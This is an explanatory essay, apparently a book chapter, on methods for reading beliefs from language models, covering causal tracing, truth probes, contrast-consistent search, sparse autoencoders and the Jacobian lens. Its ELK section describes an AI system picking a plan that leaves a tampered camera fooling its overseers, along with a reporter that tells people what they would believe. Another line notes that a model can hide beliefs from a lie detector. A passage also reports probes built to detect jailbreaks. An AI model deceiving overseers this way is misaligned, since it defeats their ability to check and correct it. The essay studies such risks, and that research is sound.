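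Causal tracing results did not predict edit success. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well at nearly every layer tested, including layers where tracing had found little effect.

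A likely explanation is that every layer adds to the same residual stream. An edit at one layer can push the output towards "Rome" strongly enough to outweigh another layer's push towards "Paris", while leaving that other layer unchanged. So a successful edit is poor evidence that the researcher has found the original fact. It also doesn't show that the trace was wrong, and Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to study where information is.

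Later results are mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that found the same weak relationship in other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing results and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one of these models, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. Some papers still use tracing to choose where to edit, as *Moir* (2026) does for six models.

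The traces can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the Eiffel Tower fact traced to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". For general rules, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that formulas and verbal descriptions peaked in earlier layers than particular instances.

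The choice of corruption also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. On GPT-2 XL, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did, and its clear peak around layer 16 was hardly visible with replacement. They recommend replacement where possible because they suspect that noise puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, where its usual mechanisms break down. Their results also depended on how they measured recovery. With replacement, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times as much effect as the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times as much when they measured the gap between the network's raw scores for the right and wrong answers.

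Tracing still gives useful evidence that particular activations affect an answer. It gives much weaker evidence that a network stores the fact in one layer, so recording "layer 16" as the belief's location would overstate the evidence.

### The cost of a million traces

Tracing even one fact takes thousands of runs. With a 10-token prompt, a 48-layer network, and 10 noise samples, restoring every activation once per sample takes 10 × 48 × 10 = 4,800 restored runs, plus one clean run and ten corrupted ones. Tracing uses several samples because any single one might be unusual. A million facts, with one prompt each, would take 4.8 billion restored runs, or about 56 days at a thousand runs per second.

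*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) saves computing time by restoring activations only at every fifth layer and the second-to-last. A 48-layer network would then have about 11 layers to restore. If the researcher also replaced the subject instead of adding noise, she would need no repeated samples, and one fact would take 10 × 11 = 110 restored runs. At the same speed, a million facts would take about 31 hours.

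She would still have to write a million prompts, each with a suitable replacement and an answer to track, and she would discover hardly any new beliefs. Meng and colleagues began with prompts that the model already completed correctly, so they could have found out by asking GPT-2 XL that it links the Space Needle with Seattle. Tracing added information about where and how the model recalls the fact.

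### Training a probe

We can use a supervised probe on beliefs that the network never states. Suppose we want to know whether a network tracks whether a key is in a chest as it reads a story. We collect many stories, and the key ends up in the chest in only some of them. We run the network on each story and save an activation x, for example at the last mention of the key. We give each activation a truth label y, which is 1 if the key is in the chest and 0 if it isn't.

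The simplest probe computes a probability from the activation with the logistic formula:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a number that shifts the result. If w·x + b is 2, the probe gives a probability of about 0.88 that the key is in the chest, and if it is −2, the probability is about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of −[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))], which is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

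We then test the probe on stories it wasn't trained on. A probe that has only memorised its training examples will fail, but passing doesn't show that the network believes anything about the key. If the chest is open in every story where it contains the key, the probe may have learned to detect an open chest, and test stories with the same coincidence won't reveal the mistake. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input, so a probe can often beat guessing on a network that has learned nothing. This is why Chalmers remarks that correlations are easy to find. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) makes the related point that a network need not use everything a probe can extract from it, as with the signal for wing position in the locust.

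An intervention can provide better evidence. We can push the activation along w, replacing x with x + αw for some number α, so that the probe's reading changes from "not in the chest" to "in the chest". If the network then continues the story as if the key were in the chest, the state affects its output in the way a belief about the key should. We should predict a specific change in the output, since a large enough push will usually change it somehow.

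### Beakers, keys and chests

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) ran such tests on BART and T5, two language models from 2019. One set of texts, called Alchemy, describes beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other, TextWorld, comes from text games in which a player walks through rooms, opens chests and picks up keys. The texts often leave the consequences of an action unstated. For example, "You pick up the key" implies that the chest that held the key is now empty, but doesn't mention the chest.

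The researchers gave a linear probe the model's representation of an object and of a proposition about it, such as "the chest is empty". The probe had to label the proposition true or false. In TextWorld, it could also label a proposition unknown if the player hadn't yet seen enough to tell. A simulation supplied the correct labels for TextWorld, and the Alchemy texts came with records of what each beaker contained. The table gives the share of cases in which the probe correctly labeled every proposition about an object, or about the whole situation.

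| | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, all beakers | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Best probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The trained model clearly carried information about the situation that the untrained one didn't, but the gap for a single beaker was only about 11 points. Without that comparison, the 75.5% accuracy would look far more impressive. The table also shows how errors accumulate when a record has to be right about everything at once. A probe that was right about each beaker 75.5% of the time, independently, would be right about all seven only 14% of the time.

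To test whether the models used this information, Belinda Li and her co-authors took two texts with the same starting state, one that emptied the first beaker and one that emptied the second. The researchers copied the representation of the second beaker from the second text into the run on the first, which should make the model treat both beakers as empty. For T5, 75.4% of the instructions it generated after this change made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% of those it generated from the two original texts. This is good evidence that the model used the information, although about a quarter of the instructions didn't fit. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the experiment as tentative evidence for an approximate representation, which seems about right for models of that age.

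### A board the network never saw

The board game Othello allowed a cleaner test. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 and D6. The network never saw the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time when tested on the full game.

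The researchers then trained probes on 80% of the examples to classify each square as black, white or empty, and tested them on the other 20%. A linear probe got at least 20% of its answers wrong at every layer. A probe with one extra layer of its own was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's seventh layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on a network with random weights. The low error rate therefore can't be explained mainly by the more powerful probe computing the board from traces of the moves, and most of that computation must have happened in the trained network.

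Kenneth Li's team intervened by adjusting the network's activations until the probe's output for a chosen square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the moves the network ranked highest with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of mismatches fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, even though these positions were absent from the training data. This is much stronger evidence of a belief about the board than the probe's accuracy alone, because the researchers could predict which moves should change.

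The team concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way, but they had tested the wrong propositions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe was then right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for black and white. Adding the probe's direction to the activations also changed the moves as predicted, with mismatches falling from 2.72 to 0.10. An observer who had tried only linear probes for "There is a black disc on E4" might have decided that the network had no clear belief about the square, when it did have a belief about whose disc was there.

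Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read. Altering the board still changed its moves, even late in the game, so the network seems to have used both the board and some quicker route. Claude 3.5 Haiku's shortcut from Dallas to Austin is similar.

### What both methods need

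Othello is unusually convenient for probing. Each of the 64 squares has three possible contents, so the rules give a complete list of 192 propositions about the board. A short program can determine which are true after any sequence of moves, and a researcher can train one three-way probe per square in a reasonable time. Most of what a language model believes comes with none of these three advantages, and it helps to consider them separately.

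A *proposition list* is the set of statements a method needs before it can test anything. In causal tracing, each item is a prompt with an answer, and in probing it is a statement or a category such as "black disc here". The list has to use roughly the same concepts as the network, as the trouble with "black" and "mine" showed. It also can't include a belief nobody has thought of, which is the problem of open-endedness.

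Supervised probes need *truth labels*, which mark which training statements are true. Tracing needs only an answer to track, which could be the model's own answer, even if it is false. Labels are expensive to get for difficult subjects and unavailable for questions that nobody can answer. They also describe the world, while the record is supposed to describe the network. If a network wrongly believes that the key is in the chest, an accurate reading of that belief counts as an error because it disagrees with the label.

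Finally, both methods need a separate computation for each proposition. Tracing takes thousands of runs per fact, or about a hundred with shortcuts. Probes need most of their computation for training, because applying a linear probe to an activation takes very little. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers in each activation, so a million linear probes at one layer would need about 1.6 billion multiplications per token, roughly as many as the model itself. Training them separately would take a million sets of labelled examples. Belinda Li and her co-authors avoided some of this training by giving one probe the proposition as well as the activation, and later researchers built probes meant to judge any statement, though such a probe still has to check each statement in turn.

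A method that removes one of these needs may still have the others. For example, a probe trained without truth labels would still need a list of propositions.

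## Judging many statements with one probe and fewer labels

Training a separate probe for every proposition is impractical, so researchers have tried to build a single probe that works for all of them. If a network's activations share a common feature whenever it processes a statement it believes, whatever the subject, a probe that detects this feature can score any statement given to the network.

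A language model may develop such a mark because it helps predict what comes next. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data with this pattern. The model quickly memorised individual facts and only later began to separate true statements from false ones along a direction in its activations, which improved its predictions.

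### One probe for every topic

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on six topics, including animals, inventions and chemical elements. They ran each statement through OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, and trained a small neural network, the probe, to estimate from the activation at the last token whether the statement was true. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, because a probe that had only learned something about animals would fail on inventions.

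Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with an extra topic and LLaMA 30B, a larger Meta model. Accuracy on the topic left out of training ranged from 69% to 97%, but the highest figures were for capitals, which overlapped with the cities in the training data. They then ran the negation tests mentioned in the section on standards for belief. The table gives the range over three late layers.

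| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, topic left out of training | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on their plain versions and on negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so a probe that scores 37% has picked up a signal that misleads it once "not" appears. The signal may be that certain words belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do even when the sentence denies the connection. The last row is the most damaging, because those probes had already been trained on the plain version of every test statement with its correct label.

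Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, got much better results with simpler statements, which the models were very likely to understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They used three sizes of LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their preferred probe needs hardly any training. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻, and uses the difference between them as the direction of truth:

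θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A statement scores high if its activation lies far along the probe's direction, θ. In the two larger models, every kind of probe tested was over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words after training only on comparisons of numbers. The training set included both "larger than" and "smaller than", and training on opposites like these generally helped. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions from false to true for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposite, but in the largest model they agreed, so larger models seem to represent truth in a more general way.

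These probes could have been measuring how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. Negated sentences can be probable but false. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, and for negated statements about cities the correlation between probability and truth is −0.63. Marks and Tegmark trained a separate probe on likely and unlikely text that stated no facts. It did worse than chance on data where probable statements tended to be false, so probability alone can't explain the success of the truth probes.

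Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction θ, by adding θ to the activations of false translations and checking whether the model then labelled them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, θ taken from plain and negated statements about cities scored 0.85 for changing false to true and 0.97 for changing true to false. The direction from a logistic probe trained on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the probe classified the translations about equally well. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe has found the direction the model uses. But the direction from the likely-text data also scored 0.70 and 0.54, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain, so the experiment is weaker evidence for a truth direction than the highest scores alone would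 be. They also could not separate truth from common belief, because all their statements were uncontroversial.

### Negations, counting and typos

Later tests mostly report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

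Probes do sometimes score near 0. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes classified almost all plain statements correctly and almost all negated ones incorrectly. By the middle layers, they classified both kinds well. *Truth is Universal* (2024) had handled negation with two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when the sentence contains "not", and reported 94% accuracy on simple statements. Poulis and colleagues found that the two directions were about equally important at layer 12, the layer the earlier paper had studied. The reversing direction dominated before that layer and faded after it. The network apparently computes the truth of a negated sentence gradually, so a probe placed too early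 reads an unfinished result.

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes can't have failed for this reason, since they read some of the last layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) attributes such failures more to the model than to the probe. It found that plain and negated statements shared a direction more consistently in more capable models.

Statements that require several steps are harder for a single probe to judge. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Its AUROC on lists of five cities was only 0.57, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained usable information about the longer lists, but the first probe's direction captured little of it. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

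A network's representation of truth can also degrade when a statement is written unusually. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into Yoda's word order. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so they were testing the network's representations and not just whether an old probe would transfer. For simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less like the model's training data. The decline was about four times as steep for MMLU, a set of exam questions. When the researchers asked the model directly whether the simple statements were true, its answers got worse even faster than the probes did. This suggests a weakness in the model's knowledge as well as in the probing method, although enough typos would make any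 sentence hard to understand.

Probes can also fail when the task or format changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to tell a model's correct answers from its mistakes fail to transfer from one task to another. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports good transfer between short conversations but poor transfer to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. One probe can judge many statements if they are short, plain and factual and the model is capable. A thought log would also need to work in the middle of long conversations and calculations, where the evidence is much less encouraging.

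### Replacing labels with logic

The probes described so far all need truth labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which instead uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the correct answer to a question.

For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and saves the network's activation at the end of each. She subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", to stop the probe from just detecting the last word. She then trains a linear probe to output p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true.

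Exactly one of the texts is true, so p⁺ and p⁻ should add up to 1. In other words, p⁺ should equal 1 − p⁻, and squaring the difference gives a penalty for incoherence:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

A probe could avoid this penalty by answering 0.5 to everything. To prevent that, Burns and colleagues added a penalty on the smaller of the two probabilities, which pushes one of them towards 0:

min(p⁺, p⁻)²

By itself, this second penalty would allow a probe to answer 0 to everything, but the first penalty would then be 1. The loss for one question is the sum of the two:

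L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The loss reaches zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. Suppose p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5² = 0.25, for a loss of 0.25. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the confident pair, even though its probabilities add up to 1.1.

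CCS is unsuitable for recording credences because, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, training pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 however unsure the network is. Giving a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4 is coherent but has a loss of 0.16, while giving them 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of only 0.0001. The loss also stays the same if we swap "true" and "false" throughout. Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the right answers and kept the better one, so the accuracy they report for CCS can't fall below 50%. They also describe a way to choose between the versions without labels, using statements joined by "and".

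Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for any bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Ideally, a method that reads beliefs rather than outputs would keep its accuracy under such prompts, as CCS did here. But the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

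### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy their loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then (h − h)² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. A probe that detects whether a question contains an even number of letters would therefore have as low a loss as one that answered every question correctly.

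The proof relies on the probe's output flipping between the two texts of each pair. It doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that such a probe can always be linear, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one of several on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, one text in each pair called a film review positive and the other called it negative. The researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes had instead learned to identify the added word with 100% accuracy.

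They replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert that everyone copied. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the reviews. In a subtler version, the task was identifying the topic of a text. Examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but the prompt didn't give her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer when the text was about a company, while still doing well on other topics. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, so the same network and data produced two conflicting records of what the network believed.

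Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may not have found the network's representation of Alice's beliefs. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion, for example, a probe could have succeeded by detecting whether it repeated one word, "positive" or "negative", or contained both.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a simpler failure on plain sentences and their negations. Their CCS probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, a probe gave plain sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average activation.

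Most of CCS's success may come from the pairs, and little from the consistency requirement. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores consistency. That method made much the same predictions when applied to the difference between the two activations in each pair. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) points out that unsupervised probes of this kind assume the wanted feature is the most prominent difference within the pairs. That difference may well be truth in a set of clean factual questions, but it may not be in a conversation with a user who has strong opinions.

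### Later repairs

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts CCS as an eigenvalue problem, which standard algebra can solve without a random starting point. Two runs should therefore find the same feature, but that feature may not be truth. VINC-S (2024) instead adds the requirement that the answer stay the same when a question is paraphrased, which should help the probe avoid features that depend on wording.

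Farquhar and colleagues doubt that further requirements will be enough, because other people's beliefs are coherent too. If a network represents what Alice believes, those beliefs can be as consistent under paraphrase and negation as the network's own. In 2022, Burns suggested that a network might have so few truth-like features that researchers could find them all and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, because tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a network predict internet text. Their argument seems stronger, although nobody has counted the features.

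Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, use unlabelled pairs for a more modest purpose. They trained a probe with labels on the question "Is the proposed answer correct?", where its AUROC was 0.815. When they changed "correct" to "incorrect", it fell to 0.650. To repair the probe, they gave models the same input under different instructions and subtracted one activation from the other. The input hadn't changed, so what was left should mostly reflect the instruction. These differences were concentrated in a few directions, typically eight. If the columns of a matrix E are those directions and w is the probe's original direction, the repaired direction is

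w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

where I is the identity matrix. This removes from w whatever lies along the eight directions. AUROC on the "incorrect" question rose to 0.802, although that question had played no part in finding them. For judging whether a response was safe, the same repair raised it from 0.480 to 0.891 on the negated question. Finding E took no labels, but finding w did.

### Reporting what a person would think

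Labels come from people, who can be fooled in ways that more labels may not fix. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of an AI system that controls the defences of a vault containing a diamond. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system would have to represent the tampering internally.

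The owners therefore train a "reporter", a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it only on simple cases, in which people can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the system's own model of the situation into human terms. If the system tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. In every training case the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They disagree only when the video would fool a person. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

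A truth probe is a simple kind of reporter. A linear probe couldn't simulate a person by itself, but if the network already represented what people believe, the probe could find that representation instead of the network's own belief. Testing the probe on facts such as "Paris is in France" can't show which of the two it has found, because people and the network agree about them. CCS has the same problem even though it doesn't use labels, because a typical person's beliefs about such facts are also coherent.

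The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers depend on details of the system's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video and the plan. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers then depend on the state but don't describe it. These worst-case arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it will. Which reporter is more likely is still an open question.

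### Someone still has to write the statements

General probes greatly reduce the computation needed to check each proposition. A truth probe needs one run of the network per statement, and CCS needs two. At a thousand runs per second, a truth probe could check a million statements in about 17 minutes, compared with 31 hours for the faster version of causal tracing. But people still have to supply the statements. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that CCS, which needs no truth labels, still needs data with clear positive and negative cases.

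Presenting a statement can also change what the network represents. Jang and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.741 when the model had read a proposed answer but not yet the question of whether it was correct, and 0.812 after the model had read the question. The question apparently prompted some of the judgement. Similarly, a high score for "Dallas is in Texas" shows that the network treats the sentence as true when it reads it, but not that it was using that belief when it answered "Austin".

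Probes that score only what the model itself says would avoid this interference, but they would miss whatever it leaves unsaid. Anthropic's alignment researchers note that a model can hide a great deal from a lie detector without asserting anything false. To find unspoken beliefs, one could copy the conversation at each token, add a statement to the copy and read the probe. Testing a million statements this way in a thousand-token conversation would take a billion runs, or nearly 12 days at the same speed, and would still miss any belief not among the million.

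## Finding active concepts and joining them into propositions

A truth probe can classify only the statements people give it. Researchers can avoid writing statements by starting from an activation and finding which concepts are active in it. Sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens both do this, and can find concepts that nobody was looking for. But concepts such as "Dallas" and "Texas" are not beliefs on their own, so a record of beliefs needs a further step that joins them into propositions.

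### A learned dictionary

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The method assumes that any one passage involves only a few of the possibly millions of concepts in a large collection of texts.

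Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual design. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer list of numbers z, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from z. Each feature has a fixed direction, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value in z. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

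L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the rebuilt activation and the original. The second is the total size of the feature values, and λ sets its weight. Suppose λ is 0.1. Three features with values 2, 1 and 1 might rebuild an activation with a squared error of 0.5, for a loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9. Forty features with values of 0.5 might cut the squared error to 0.1, but the loss would rise to 0.1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.1. Training therefore favours the three-feature version, although it is less accurate. Many recent versions of the method drop the second term and keep only the K largest feature values, setting the rest to zero.

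Researchers don't tell the autoencoder which concepts to look for, so they have to work out afterwards what each feature means. They usually show a language model some texts on which the feature is strong and others on which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. To check the answer, they have a model mark which other texts contain that concept, and compare the marks with the feature's values on those texts. One feature labeled "Byzantine Empire" was active on English, French and Spanish texts about the eastern Roman Empire.

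One could log active concepts by running the encoder on the activation at every token and recording the label and value of each feature above zero. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and on the order of 100 were active at each token. At that rate, a thousand-token conversation would produce about 100,000 entries for a single layer.

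Claude 3 Sonnet could name the boroughs of London, but among 34 million features, Templeton's team found ones for just over half of the boroughs. It is hard to say how typical this is, because nobody has a list of the concepts a real model represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore used artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs it tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, while still accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to work with, but an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well without finding the right concepts.

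### Known and unknown concepts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from a practical test. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, even when the prompt included a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on prompts with different jailbreaks from those used in training.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

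Ordinary probes also did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks when the team trained them on the rebuilt activations x̂. This is the most worrying result for a log, because it suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They had found the features useful for spotting accidental formatting differences between their datasets, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

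Peng and colleagues reply that the negative results come from tasks in which someone chooses the concept beforehand. Kantamneni's team, for example, used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. A probe on the original activation has an advantage there, since a sparse autoencoder can only lose information when it rebuilds the activation. But such a probe can't list concepts that nobody has specified, and Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to that task. They cite research that used features to discover what makes people click on news headlines, and Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

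A thought log is also meant to help people discover the unknown, so the distinction supports using sparse autoencoders for it. But information can still be lost. If the features leave out harmful intent, people searching the log for surprises won't find it. Smith and colleagues also mention "feature absorption", in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For instance, a feature for cities in Texas might not activate on "Dallas" because a Dallas feature already covers it. An active feature can therefore be a useful lead, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

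### Words the model is poised to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a way to read concepts without training a dictionary. The J-lens finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later.

Suppose we change an activation slightly in one of the middle layers. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's vectors, both at the same token and at later ones. If the change is small, its effect is roughly proportional to its size, so we can describe it with a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian. In a single prompt, these derivatives depend partly on what the model happens to be doing with the activation there. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the effect it tends to have in general, so they took an average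 over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over all prompts and all tokens t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream at the last layer and token t′. To read an activation h from layer ℓ, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own method of turning its last vector into words:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

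The function norm rescales the vector, the matrix W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, producing a ranked list of tokens. After the researchers have computed J_ℓ once, each reading takes little more than two matrix multiplications.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and reads a middle layer as if it were the last. It works fairly well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. Another older method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the answer and skip the steps before it. On a question whose answer was "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", exposing the intermediate step. The J-lens's readings made sense from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Earlier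 readings were mostly noise, and later ones mainly showed the next token.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

In another test, Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". To check that the model was using it, the researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two amounts. The model then answered "6". On 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, the swap made the expected new answer the model's top choice 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

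A single direction can affect the answers to several questions. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between numbers did. The model may do simple arithmetic in some other way, or the representation of a number it uses in arithmetic may differ from the direction for the number's name.

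The lens can also reveal a concept that is active while the model is writing about something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

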